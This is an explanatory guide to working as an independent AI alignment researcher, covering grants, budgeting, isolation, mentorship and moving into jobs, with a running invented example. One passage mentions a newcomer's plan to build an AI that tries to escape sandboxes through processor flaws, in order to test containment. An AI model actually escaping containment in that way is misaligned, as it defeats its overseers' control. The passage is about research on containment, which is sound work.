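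This is a reasonable argument against writing a page of comments for everyone, but telling applicants roughly how close they came would take seconds. An applicant who scored 2.7 in August 2023 missed the threshold only because the fund was short of money, while one who scored −1 needed a different plan, yet both could receive the same rejection. Knowing this would help applicants decide whether to try again, though a score based on one manager's opinion might also give them false confidence.

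Zhang told rejected applicants that the fund's decisions were noisy and its managers were bound to make mistakes. He said those who still believed in their projects should look for money elsewhere or continue in their own time. The guest manager who advised applicants to send rough plans suggested getting comments from people who know the subject but are less busy than grantmakers, then reapplying with a new version. Lena's obvious choice is the researcher who commented on her mini-project, who may also be willing to act as a reference.

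## Living on grants and working alone

Suppose Lena's application had succeeded and she had left her part-time job with $40,000 for six months of research. No employer would withhold tax, contribute to her health insurance or give her paid holidays. In the United States, self-employed people usually pay income tax plus both the employer's and the employee's share of payroll tax, which together come to about 15 percent of most earnings.

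Shimi explained that self-employment in France also makes it harder to rent a flat, get a loan or pay into unemployment insurance. He received his funding through a nonprofit that could handle the taxes and paperwork, and said that a proper contract helped a lot with those problems.

Independent researchers also have to provide their own equipment and office support. One worked on an old laptop and then an old desktop, both of which occasionally broke down, and later regretted not buying better equipment sooner. Another missed having an institution to promote the work and help with proofreading and graphic design.

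### How long the money lasts

Lena's runway is the number of months she can live on the money she already has. Her invented budget comes to $3,000 a month:

| Item | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Rent and utilities | $1,300 |
| Food and household goods | $550 |
| Health insurance | $500 |
| Transport, phone and everything else | $350 |
| A desk in a shared office | $200 |
| Computing | $100 |

If a researcher sets aside a quarter of a $40,000 grant for tax, she has $30,000 to live on. Six months of research costs her $18,000, and the remaining $12,000 lasts another four months. If she had asked for only $24,000, she would have had $18,000 after tax and nothing left at the end of the project.

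Suppose she waits until the six months are over before applying for another grant, and the funder takes two months to decide and a third to pay. If the funder approves the grant, the money arrives when she has $3,000 left. If it rejects her application, she has enough for two more months, but another application would take three. She could apply earlier, but then she would have less to show for the first grant.

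This problem is worse with shorter grants. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes a two-month trial that the LTFF paid for. After the first month, the researcher knew they wanted to continue, so they applied to another programme, Lightspeed Grants, which turned them down. They signed up with a food delivery service to pay the rent by delivering pizzas while they waited to hear from other funders.

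Lena can improve her chances by applying to several funders at once. If three funders each had a 37.4 percent chance of accepting her, the LTFF's rate in 2022 and early 2023, and their decisions were independent, her chance of getting at least one grant would be

1 − (1 − 0.374)³ ≈ 0.75, or about 75 percent.

In practice, funders' decisions are correlated, mainly because every funder sees the same plan, the same public post and probably the same references. If one funder finds a serious flaw, the others are likely to find it too. Suppose half of applicants are strong and have a 60 percent chance with each funder, while the other half have a 14.8 percent chance. The average is still 37.4 percent, but the average chance of at least one success in three falls to 66 percent because the weaker half receives most of the rejections.

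A rejection is therefore evidence about an applicant's chances elsewhere. In this example, applicants who don't know which group they belong to should estimate their chance with the second funder at 29 percent after one rejection, and with the third at 23 percent after two. If the funders always agreed, applying to three instead of one would not raise the chance of getting a grant.

Funders can also run short of money at the same time, as happened after FTX collapsed. If three applications each had the LTFF's later acceptance rate of 19.3 percent and their outcomes were independent, the chance of getting at least one grant would be only 47 percent.

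### Leaving a job before or after the first grant

Wentworth advises people to work on research full-time from their first grant, if not sooner. He left his job about a year before his first grant. Leaving early mainly frees up time. Lena studied for 520 hours over six months while working part-time. At 40 hours a week, this would have taken her 13 weeks. Some jobs also leave people too tired to do research in the evenings.

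The main drawback is that people may run out of money before anyone funds them. One commenter on Wentworth's guide worried that people who long for the imagined life of an independent researcher, as the commenter once had, might give up a good career without enough savings or family support. The commenter would have told their younger self to try independent research only if failure would not be too hard on them psychologically.

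Steven Byrnes, a physicist in Boston and the blogger whose story Wentworth recommends to newcomers, took much less financial risk. In March 2019 he chose alignment as his fourth long-term hobby. He felt he had few qualifications and little time, and hoped eventually to write helpful comments on other people's posts. Around June 2020 he began looking for money to work on alignment full-time.

The LTFF rejected him but told him exactly what his application lacked. He had so little time that he found the advice hard to follow, and he worked through it gradually. Meanwhile, people passed the rejected application around, and a few months later he received an offer from another funder. Applications to different funders can therefore be connected in a way that helps the applicant.

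In his announcement of the one-year grant, Byrnes thanked Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, and the CEA donor lottery. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations, and a randomly drawn winner decides where all the money goes. Before the grant, he had done his research in "little bits of time squeezed between work and kids". He kept his industry job until the new income was certain, so he had no gap in employment. He planned to study how the human brain works and apply what he learned to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything people can.

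Steven Byrnes recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* that he got the grant in 2021 and that the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, hired him the following year. He says he still does mostly independent reading and research there. He studies how to give good motives to an AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does. In *My AGI safety research*, from December 2025, he thanks Astera and its founder, Jed McCaleb, for more than three years of support. In August 2026 he was still a research fellow at Astera and had published eight posts on LessWrong since the beginning of June.

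Byrnes and Wentworth agree on going full-time once a grant arrives, but they differ over what to do before then. Byrnes's way is safer but slow, and he found it exhausting to combine his hobby with a full-time job and children. He took about two years to go from choosing the hobby to doing it full-time, which may be too long for somebody who thinks advanced AI is only a few years away. His success is also weak evidence of how often this works, because people who blog in their free time and never find a funder have less reason to write about it.

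The choice depends mostly on savings and whether the person can go back. Another reader of Wentworth's guide had just given notice at work and had enough money for about three years, so they could spend a year on research, fail, and still have two years to find something else. Lena has enough money for four months at most, so she should keep her part-time job until she has a grant, and ask for enough to support her while she looks for the next one.

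She should also check that she could return to her old job or find one like it. One person left a career working with children for what they hoped would be more important work, though not necessarily on AI. If it went badly, they planned to rely on their family or return to their old career. When it did, neither plan worked, partly because their mental health had become so poor that they could no longer do the old job as well as before. Taking unpaid leave or doing a short trial is safer than resigning.

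Researchers who find one funder may not find another. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a researcher describes having nine months of funding, then giving up after two funds rejected them.

### Working without colleagues

Independent researchers can work on whatever they like, and many enjoy it. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* calls the life "fantastic" and compares it to what academics hope for when they get tenure. But independent researchers have to decide for themselves whether they have done enough for the day and whether they can take a day off. They may feel guilty when they take one, especially if they worry about wasting donors' money. The work is also hard to explain to friends and family.

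*My first year in AI alignment* describes similar problems over a longer period. Its author, a software engineer who had dropped out of college twice, spent most of 2022 on a theory of optimization. They had no research partners or mentors and didn't regularly talk to anyone about the work. They called this "an ongoing failure of mine". Every morning they had to choose what to do, usually without a clear reason to prefer one task to another. They couldn't decide, for example, whether to spend half a year on mathematics textbooks.

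That researcher cared little about status and thought independent work suited them unusually well. Someone who needs more encouragement may start looking for it in votes and comments, which can be the only response they get for weeks. Some of the people who read their posts may also judge their grant applications, so a badly received post can feel like a threat to their income. This makes it hard to follow the older researcher's advice not to tie their self-worth to the forum.

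Moving somewhere with other alignment researchers can make independent work less isolating, but much of a person's life may then depend on one small community. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people can work, live and spend their weekends with others from AI safety. A researcher in Oxford could use a desk at Trajan House, an office for effective altruism organisations, because they had an LTFF grant. Someone in that position who loses their grant may also lose their desk and daily company. They may also find it hard to admit doubts about the work to friends who have built their lives around it.

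Constant company can also make it harder to rest. In the summer of 2026, people at Constellation, a shared office in the Bay Area, discussed AI safety over lunch, at home and at evening events. One person who spent that summer there described another resident who already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and who burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. The person who described this had seen several cases of burnout there, but thought the closeness was also valuable because it made an unusual career less lonely.

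### What surveys have found

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey by the psychology writer Spencer Greenberg's team, which 80,000 Hours discussed on its podcast in 2026. The team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45.

| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
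| Imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's position | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |

Just over half of respondents said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer, which would make all these figures too high.

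The published results don't separate independent researchers from employees, so they can't show whether working alone makes things worse. A smaller survey, of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or wanted to, has the same limitation. About two-thirds of them said they sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected. For people who live on grants and work alone, the evidence is still mostly first-person accounts like the ones above.

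People also disagree about the cause. One explanation is that thinking about human extinction all day is distressing, and that taking a holiday is hard to justify when so much seems to be at stake. A commenter on the larger survey thought insecure work might explain much of the distress instead. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51 percent had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work. Postdocs also compete for scarce permanent jobs and move between temporary positions, but their work doesn't usually involve thinking about extinction. Another commenter objected that AI safety is comparatively well funded. This is true of the field as a whole, but a researcher whose grant is about to end still has insecure work.

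If insecurity is the main cause, longer grants would probably help independent researchers more than therapy would. A person on one-year grants applies for money half as often as someone on six-month grants, and has longer to produce something before the next application. The figures don't show which cause is the main one, and a person can easily suffer from both.

### Offices, peers and accountability

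The researcher on the two-month trial worked from home in the first month and at the local effective altruism office in the second. They said having a desk there made a lot of difference. Colleagues made them take breaks, listened when they were stuck and gave them quick feedback. This is one person's comparison, and the second month might have been easier anyway after a month of practice.

Independent researchers can also work in places unconnected to alignment. The researcher in Oxford had asked for only two days a week at Trajan House. They spent the rest of their time at a £200-a-month desk in a building shared with other charities, in cafes, and in the university's main library, which cost about £30 a year. This arrangement gave them some contact with alignment researchers without making them dependent on a single office. It would also suit somebody who finds it hard to stop thinking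 about AI.

Residential centres can save people much more money. The EA Hotel in Blackpool, an English seaside town, opened in 2018 to offer free or cheap room and board to people studying or doing research. Free room and board would cut Lena's costs from $3,000 a month to $1,150, so her remaining $12,000 would last more than ten months instead of four. She would also have company. But she would have to leave her friends, and if she fell out with the other residents, she might have to find a new home and workplace at once.

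Many people want someone to work with, and respondents to an AI Safety Support survey asked for such opportunities, according to *AI safety career bottlenecks survey responses responses*. Even a loose collaboration can help with motivation, because people don't want to look lazy in front of a partner. For those who can't find one, online forums provide some company. Byrnes wrote on Manifund that he couldn't have entered the field without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that he still relied on them heavily.

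Other groups offer emotional support. Rethink Wellbeing runs free courses in which small groups of peers practise cognitive behavioural therapy, which aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its operations lead said that earlier courses, for a general effective altruism audience, suggested a gain of four to eight productive hours a week. That would be a very large effect for a free course, but the estimate comes from the organisation that runs it. More help may also be available than people use. A directory listed 80 coaches and therapists, but one coach had received only about a dozen inquiries from the effective altruism community in nearly five years, not counting those at conferences.

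A simpler remedy is accountability, where somebody asks the researcher what they plan to do and later checks whether they did it. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describes a field-builder called JJ, who met about two newcomers a week and followed up with them. JJ had noticed that people always put off applying to the LTFF, so he began suggesting that they write a draft, which at least made them read the application form.

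Byrnes still has an "accountability buddy" and uses to-do lists, wall calendars and time-tracking software. He found 2025 especially hard because he had moved from neuroscience, where he made quick progress, to the alignment problem itself, which he compared to wading through waist-deep mud. He kept a list of what he had learned since the year before to keep his spirits up. With a secure position, he no longer had to look for money while he was stuck, though the research was no easier.

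The researcher in *My first year in AI alignment* needed closer supervision because of a lifelong attention problem. The researcher paid graduate students the minimum wage to sit nearby and do their own work, and spent about a fifth of the time discussing problems with them. The researcher called this the best remedy found so far, since each extra hour scheduled meant another hour of research. At $15 an hour, though, 20 hours a week would cost about $1,300 a month, as much as Lena's rent and utilities. Funders could reasonably pay for it, as it would cost less than a second researcher and might greatly increase the first one's output.

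MATS gives its participants research managers, who help them plan, notice when they are stuck and keep to deadlines. Someone on an individual grant usually has to arrange this help themselves. Lena could ask a friend who knows nothing about AI to call every Friday and go through her list of tasks. The friend could check whether she had finished the experiment she planned, but she would need someone who knows the field to judge whether it was worth doing.

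## Mentors, feedback and the quality of research done alone

Lena's friend can find out on Friday whether she ran an experiment, but a mentor might have told her beforehand not to run it. During her six-month plan, she spent 60 hours improving a probe before she found that asking the model directly worked better. Someone who had supervised similar projects would probably have told her to try that first, which would have taken an afternoon.

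### What a mentor adds to reading

When Nanda began supervising people, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. He considers thinking of good research questions one of the slowest skills to learn, so a mentor who supplies the question lets a beginner practise the other skills. The mentor can also say when to stop, because someone who has put four hours into a project can see that it won't work more easily than a learner who has put in a month and wants it to succeed.

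*How (not) to choose a research project* describes a group who set out to find the single most important problem in alignment and then think of ways to study it. They had trouble coming up with ideas, and they couldn't be sure they had the right problem, because that is hard to judge before doing any research. They concluded that they should have listed several very important problems and looked for a clever way to make progress on any of them, advice an experienced supervisor could have given them at the start.

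Mentors also know about unpublished failures. Few people write up an idea they dropped after two weeks, so a newcomer can't learn about it by reading, but someone who was there can quickly explain why it didn't work.

Research taste is harder to pass on, and Nanda suggests learning it by imitation. Before each meeting, the learner writes down what they expect the mentor to say, then compares. They can also compare ratings of research ideas. Suppose Lena privately rates three ideas 8, 6 and 3 out of 10, and her mentor rates them 3, 6 and 7. When she asks about the first and third, she may learn that the first would be interesting only if it worked perfectly, while the third would be useful whatever the result. In an hour, she has corrected two judgements that could have taken months to test by doing the projects. People without a mentor can practise on papers by reading the introduction, guessing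 the method and results, and then checking, though they will mostly be practising on projects that succeeded.

Imitation passes on a mentor's mistakes too. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT, who worked on those problems for about ten years, warns that people often go for years without questioning assumptions they took from others. TsviBT advises mentors of very motivated people to keep their advice abstract. A climbing coach doing this might suggest trying a wider variety of moves, rather than telling a climber where to put a foot. Nanda's approach probably suits beginners learning established methods, while TsviBT's suits people who have the basics and need to find new methods. TsviBT admits they don't know how well abstract advice worked for the people they mentored.

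Joining an organisation doesn't guarantee good supervision. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a team whose mentor talked with them for four hours a day, about one week in six. Assuming five working days, that averages more than three hours a week. Yet the account calls the arrangement "pretty bad for feedback loops" and says a short weekly meeting would have been better. The mentor had said that weekly meetings would be more of a burden for him. The account also describes a growing fear of raising disagreements with him, which made the long conversations less useful.

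### How newcomers arrive at the same idea

Wentworth quotes Shimi's remark that people looking for a direction nobody has tried mostly take "the most obvious direction which everyone else has tried". Most newcomers know how to program, have some experience of machine learning and have read the same introductions to alignment, so an idea that feels new to one of them has probably occurred to many others. If the others gave it up without writing about it, the newcomer finds nothing on the subject and thinks everyone has overlooked it.

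A single comment can keep a newcomer from repeating existing work. In the comments on Wentworth's guide, one reader was studying how to use flaws in processors to break out of sandboxes, closed environments for running untrusted programs. The reader suggested building a simple AI that tries to escape from sandboxes, then an unbreakable sandbox to contain it. Someone replied that other people had already written guidelines for AI containment, which the reader, who was new to the field, had not heard of. That reply may have saved the reader weeks of work. A mentor could also have asked what the reader's unusual knowledge of processors might add to the guidelines.

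Newcomers can't avoid the problem just by questioning everything. TsviBT gives the example of people who interrupt a discussion of alignment to ask what AI should be aligned to. The question is important and has no satisfactory answer, but people often ask it because it is the easiest challenge to raise. Meanwhile, they miss what a more experienced researcher is trying to tell them.

People who work alone for years may also drift away from the problems that matter to their field. In an LTFF evaluation quoted on the discussion page *Independent research*, Daniel Eth called this the largest pitfall for long-term independent researchers. The researcher Eth was evaluating had avoided it, but her work still got less attention than Eth thought it deserved. Eth recommended that she share more unfinished work so that people could criticise it sooner and know what she was working on.

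### Hobbhahn's advice

In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn starts from an apparent paradox: organisations often want to hire people who can do good research alone, but people who lack the skills are unlikely to produce it. He argues that independent research still makes sense for many people, including those who mainly want to learn, have an agenda no organisation is pursuing, can't find a vacancy, don't want a full-time job or simply prefer independence. He thinks the clearest case for independent research lasting less than a year is a side project or a change of field. Master's and doctoral students, for example, already have some research skills and can use them on alignment even if their main work is on something else.

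He expects most people to stay independent for about half a year. Wentworth told a reader of his guide who planned to spend eight weeks on a first attempt at alignment research that 12 to 16 would be more appropriate, because getting started would take some of the time.

Hobbhahn describes what he thinks usually happens. Someone writes a proposal that seems plausible to a person with general knowledge of alignment, and a funder approves it. The work goes well at first. Then the researcher meets an obstacle, narrows the project, finds it still too ambitious, and picks out a small part of the original question. The grant is about to end, so they publish what they have. Readers are kind about it, but the researcher is disappointed and moves on to something else.

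Each of these decisions is reasonable, but nobody who knew the subject well looked at the project between the grant decision and the final post. Hobbhahn's main advice is therefore to arrange such checks oneself, because they won't happen otherwise.

He recommends first writing two or three pages on the project's goal, how it would help, the steps involved and its relation to earlier work, then asking someone more senior whether the project is worthwhile and whether one person could do it. A researcher who asks too early gets comments they could have thought of themselves, but by waiting too long they may waste weeks on a plan that can't work.

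He also recommends committing from the start to publishing a post that answers the research question, even if the answer is that nothing worked. When deciding whether to continue, he asks how likely further work is to change his final decision. If Lena would abandon a method even after another successful experiment, she can skip the experiment. He also rejects the idea that new research is always better than repeating earlier work.

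Hobbhahn thinks people funded to pursue their own agenda should sooner or later become mentors. He argues that if an agenda is new and a funder finds it convincing, it is probably worth more than one person's time. His example is Wentworth, whose MATS participants became better researchers and produced concrete results. A mentor's group may eventually become an organisation, but it doesn't have to.

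This argument is weaker for hits-based grants. A fund may support a project that it expects to fail, because success would be very valuable, but that is a poor reason to put five more people on it. Some original researchers are also bad teachers. But experienced people have to come from somewhere, and somebody who has worked alone for two years knows which mistakes a newcomer is likely to make.

### Do most people do worse research alone?

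Hobbhahn says some people excel when they do research alone and others get almost nothing out of it. Researchers disagree about what this means for the field.

A commenter on *Consider giving money to people not projects* called it a common belief that most people do worse alignment research independently than in a university, nonprofit or company. A researcher who had worked for a year and a half at FAR AI, a nonprofit research organisation, argued for this view elsewhere, on the grounds that people become good researchers mainly by working with better ones and that most independent researchers can't do so. The researcher could think of no other field in which beginners work alone without structure or supervision.

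Some independent researchers' accounts support this. One researcher in London had spent nine months building skills and several more on research. They found it hard to know whether to stick with an idea because each attempt took so long and nobody more experienced was giving feedback. Another thought they would be much more effective in a group, where people could share routine code and point out each other's mistakes.

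One person answered that Einstein had done his best work in similar conditions, but a single genius is little evidence about most people. The same person argued more convincingly that preparadigmatic research is probably easier to do alone than research in an established field, and that a few people who found new approaches could make up for many who produce nothing useful.

A commenter on *Consider giving money to people not projects* said that most of the best alignment work seemed to come from independent researchers and very small organisations. The commenter accepted that many independent researchers never make progress and that organisations get more reliable work from the people they hire, but thought much of that reliable work did more harm than good.

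Both sides could be right, because one is talking about most people and the other about the best work. In an invented example, 100 people work alone. Ten each produce work worth 30 points and the other 90 produce nothing, so the average is 3. Another 100 equally able people work in organisations, and each produces work worth 2 points. Ninety percent of the first group would have done better in an organisation, yet the first group's average is higher. A funder who supports many people might therefore prefer the first group, but a newcomer has only one career and no good way to know in advance whether they are one of the ten.

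The commenter's examples of very small organisations, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, also weaken the case for working alone. The commenter compared these two nonprofits to teams of three or four, and people in a team that small have colleagues who read their drafts and tell them when an idea is bad. The success of such teams is a good argument against large institutions, but it doesn't show that a person should work alone.

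#### Whether laboratories change what people work on

The same commenter argued that AI companies turn alignment researchers into capabilities researchers, who make AI systems more powerful, because people who get stuck on a hard alignment problem in a company can always move to ordinary engineering, where they are useful at once. In universities, the commenter said, they may start chasing academic prestige instead. The commenter knew of one promising researcher who had joined a lab and was writing a document to persuade colleagues about which research mattered. The commenter preferred this to capabilities work, but it had replaced the research that had seemed promising.

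*What just happened?* suggests why such a change can be hard to notice. A researcher can justify almost any project as a way to gain time for alignment later, or to prevent a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The essay argues that the alignment community was bad at challenging this reasoning, especially from powerful people, so the boundary between the two kinds of research gradually weakened. If so, independent researchers aren't entirely protected from this either, since they belong to the same community and some hope to be hired by the companies.

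A researcher could test the argument by following people with the same interests who received offers from AI companies, then comparing the later work of those who accepted with that of those who declined. Counting former alignment researchers who now do capabilities work isn't enough, because some of them might have changed direction anyway. No such comparison seems to exist, and the commenter's evidence is personal observation.

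#### Problems that institutions find hard to see

TsviBT gives a different reason to work outside institutions. The most important problems in alignment tend to have low legibility, meaning it is hard to explain to a stranger what the problem is or what progress would look like. People who choose them are therefore less likely to get funding, jobs, mentors or collaborators. By this argument, a field that relies on institutions will neglect these problems. TsviBT thinks research limited to what is convenient to measure or prove will also miss them.

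Knowing a researcher personally can get around some of this. A donor in the discussion of *Consider giving money to people not projects* had given a few thousand dollars, unasked, to friends who were doing important work and struggling for money. The donor called this "legibility arbitrage", because a friend may understand a project that takes two hours to explain and justify. A strong majority of the people the donor supported later won large grants or contracts from respected organisations, always after years of making their projects clearer. This is encouraging, but the donor chose the friends and reported the results, nobody knows how the friends would have done without the gifts, and winning a large grant doesn't necessarily mean the research is good.

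Ngo takes nearly the opposite view from TsviBT. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until somebody turns it into code or theorems, and that they will have to do this themselves. His main exception is work on how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. He accepts that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, but advises anyone who tries it to choose research that gives quick feedback. *Rant on LW culture about how to do research* objects to the forum's ideal of attacking the hardest part of a problem first. Its author had watched alignment researchers at work and found that they relied heavily on earlier research and experiments, and progressed through small improvements.

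On both views, the problems that give people the best reason to work outside institutions are also the ones where a person working alone is least likely to notice a mistake. To help with this, TsviBT suggests a game in which a builder proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AI and a breaker looks for the fundamental reason it can't work. One person can play both parts. TsviBT wants newcomers to break about five proposals before doing much else, and to play five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. The game is good practice, but people who play it alone will miss flaws that only someone else would see.

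#### What would settle the question

One way to test whether organisations improve people's research is to compare people whom a programme or employer narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected who then worked alone. The two groups should have been about equally good at the start, and experienced researchers could rate their work with the names removed. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for alignment. Comparing all independents with everyone in organisations would be simpler but less fair. Organisations hire the applicants who look strongest, so their work might be better even if the organisation added nothing.

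Even then, the raters would disagree. Ngo lists Wentworth's work on natural abstractions among the directions that newcomers overrate, although Wentworth is the field's best-known example of a successful independent researcher. However, when Wentworth and Evan Hubinger discussed how each would judge grant applications, they expected to rank them differently but mostly agree on which were good enough to fund. If they were right, a panel could probably find out whether most people produce weaker work alone, but it would have much more trouble deciding where the best work comes from.

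For now, the case for supervision is strongest for beginners who run experiments, because other people already know the methods and the common mistakes. Working alone makes more sense for people who have already learned to do research and have an agenda no employer wants, though they still need critics.

### Why mentors are scarce

Ngo calls alignment "mentorship-constrained". A mentor needs years of experience, and few people have worked in such a young field for long. Mentoring also takes time from the mentor's own research. A senior researcher who spends two hours a week on each of five newcomers, including reading their drafts, gives up a quarter of a 40-hour week.

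The FAR AI researcher, writing in the months after FTX collapsed, described how the shortage sustains itself. Courses and short programmes had brought many junior people into the field, but existing organisations could hire only a few each year. New organisations could have employed the rest but needed experienced leaders. So junior people worked on grants instead, and the researcher doubted they would become senior that way. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* raises the same problem from the newcomer's side: if the best groups accept only people who are already very good, how does anyone get good enough to join?

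Another commenter was more hopeful and guessed that the best junior researchers could lead teams after a year or two of independent research. Someone else thought AI companies were the best places to develop new leaders, since people who learn there can leave to start their own groups. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. But a company has little reason to help its senior staff leave.

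The shortage continued in September 2025, when Nanda was still telling everyone who emailed him asking for mentorship to apply to his MATS group.

### Getting supervision without a job

Newcomers are more likely to get a reply from less famous people. Nanda recommends writing to the first author of a paper instead of the well-known last author. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and tends to receive fewer such emails. The sender should explain early on who they are and what they have done, and ask for something small. Lena could link to her attempt to repeat the author's experiment and ask one question about it. She might later ask for a half-hour conversation, which might lead to regular advice, but few people will agree to mentor a stranger in reply to a first email. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* also encourages people to write to researchers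 about their papers, and tells them not to take it personally when someone is too busy to answer.

Joint projects are another source of criticism. Hobbhahn says they can range from a short monthly call to close collaboration. Newcomers have to find partners themselves, because most people don't announce what they are working on. Lena could look for people who have posted about lie detection, or ask around at a conference. Two beginners can find errors in each other's code and keep each other from giving up, but they may both miss a flaw that an expert would see at once. One independent researcher suggests starting with small contributions to open-source research software, such as TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability tool. Its maintainers have a reason to review code closely before adopting it.

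Hobbhahn thinks joining a programme with mentors is "almost surely better" than working alone if the subject fits, and tells people to apply even if they expect a rejection. Answering the application questions can be good practice. MATS, which often leads to a job, is full-time, but AI Safety Camp and SPAR let people join a supervised project part-time and online. Lena could do either of these without giving up her income. She would have to work on somebody else's question, but at her stage that is mostly an advantage.

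People who can't find anyone to give them feedback sometimes invent colleagues. The researcher who recommended TransformerLens writes up the minutes of imaginary meetings between an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no attachment to the project, and has also had GPT-4 play these parts. Today's models contain far more knowledge than GPT-4 and can produce a page of objections in a minute. But in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, automated reviewers listed the most serious flaws among minor complaints, so someone who already knows the subject still has to pick out the important objections.

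Finally, the supervisor doesn't have to work on alignment. Ngo points out that most of the best researchers and mentors are in other fields, and suggests that people with little experience work in a professor's lab or take an internship at an AI company. A specialist in statistics or machine learning can teach Lena to design an experiment and notice when a result is due to chance, even if neither of them knows whether lie detection will make advanced AI safer. Lena would need to ask someone else about that. Because a doctorate takes years, however, Ngo warns prospective doctoral students to make sure the supervisor would be excited to supervise work relevant to alignment.

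Whether a doctorate is worth the time depends partly on how soon advanced AI arrives. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that a mentor is a key part of learning to create research agendas. If transformative AI is ten years away, a person who starts a doctorate now would have about five years to lead research after finishing. If it arrives in less than five years, the author agrees that a doctorate looks unattractive. Nanda, who doesn't have a doctorate, adds that supervision varies wildly in quality and that a bad supervisor can make a student miserable.

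Students can also leave early. One commenter on Wentworth's guide advised treating only about the first two years of a doctorate as preparation and doing alignment research after that. The commenter was in the seventh year of a doctorate, writing a thesis that was very unlikely to be useful for alignment.

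## How independent work leads to a job

A job would give Lena the supervision she lacks, but the shortage of mentors also makes employers reluctant to hire people who need a lot of supervision. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations often had money for junior staff but too few senior people to train them. They therefore preferred candidates who could work with little guidance from the start.

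### What employers look for

The employers MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who had, ahead of degrees, interviews and even publications. They learned little from ordinary academic references, because professors praise nearly all their students, but they gave weight to a reference from a safety researcher they knew.

MATS helps its participants get such references, so it benefits if employers value them. But Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, described the same preference in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. He found it much easier to take on people he already knew, because he had to vet strangers first.

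Nanda puts more weight on published research. In his guide to interpretability, he calls it the best credential for getting a job, a doctoral place or a mentor, and says good work counts even if the researcher did it alone. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, also strongly recommends publishing. Several of the leaders thought a short course or fellowship could give a talented person enough background in AI safety to get hired, but not for technical research.

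Published work can bring a stranger to an employer's attention, and a reference then helps the employer decide whether to trust the work. Nanda lists references among the benefits of having a mentor.

In BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers say their main difficulty is finding people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk. Candidates can show this through years of experience or a few impressive projects. Independent research should help, because a short programme often gives employers too little evidence. Some of the employers MATS interviewed said three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

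The researcher who recommended TransformerLens also guessed that employers prefer self-directed people, but had no first-hand knowledge of how the big AI companies work. They had left a job, studied for six months and then begun independent research. They said the work had taught them a lot and created many opportunities, but they did not yet have strong evidence that the research was good.

Few advertised AI safety jobs are open to beginners. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations. About 6 percent were open to people early in their careers, and 46 percent had senior titles. Only 11 roles stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four. The count is a small personal project. It includes roles for managers and other staff as well as researchers, and leaves out jobs that organisations fill without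 advertising.

### Getting hired for published work

The most direct way to move from independent research to a job is to publish something good and apply with it. Even if Lena's post on lie detection impressed an employer, she would still face coding tests, interviews and questions about her references. Some companies now allow AI assistants in coding interviews. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that hiring at the leading AI companies can take three to six months. He guessed that a junior software engineer at one of them earns about $350,000 a year, nearly four times what Wentworth expected to make in 2021.

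Byrnes went from blogging to a grant and then to the Astera Institute, which pays him to continue his own research. Most employers, however, already have a research agenda and want help with it.

Nanda also went from independent work to a job, but he had already worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, whose research on image models had drawn him to interpretability. After working independently, he joined Google DeepMind, where he now runs the mechanistic interpretability team, according to 80,000 Hours. One of his best-known results explains how a small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic used to tell time on a clock face. By studying the numbers inside the network, he found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves.

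One person can do this kind of project alone on a small budget. But Nanda had learned the methods from one of the people who developed them, and a future employer could ask his former colleagues about him. His career shows that an experienced researcher can leave one organisation, work independently and join another. It is much weaker evidence that a newcomer can get a similar job with a similar paper.

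### From a study grant to a mentored programme

Jay Bailey got into MATS five months after receiving an LTFF grant to study. He had a computer science degree from a university ranked around 1,000th in the world and had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years, including 18 months at Amazon. He knew little mathematics, and his only experience of machine learning was half of an online course.

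He asked the fund for 50, 75 or 100 percent of what he was earning as a contractor. He told the managers that he didn't expect the full amount and might turn down the lowest. They gave him 75 percent, plus money for tutoring and computing.

Bailey had planned to take a full course in linear algebra before learning PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps newcomers, worked on the plan with him, and people at laboratories he hoped to join suggested changes. They persuaded him to drop many of the prerequisites and learn mathematics alongside the engineering.

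He began with reinforcement learning and reproduced several standard algorithms. After a couple of months he realized he needed to understand transformers, so he switched to studying them. The change was easy because he had left part of his plan open. He also worked through a machine-learning bootcamp's curriculum and took an introductory AI safety course with a discussion group.

He had planned to study 25 hours a week but managed about 20. Over five months that comes to roughly 430 hours at most, fewer than the 520 in Lena's plan. He often felt he had done little in a week, but was happy with the total.

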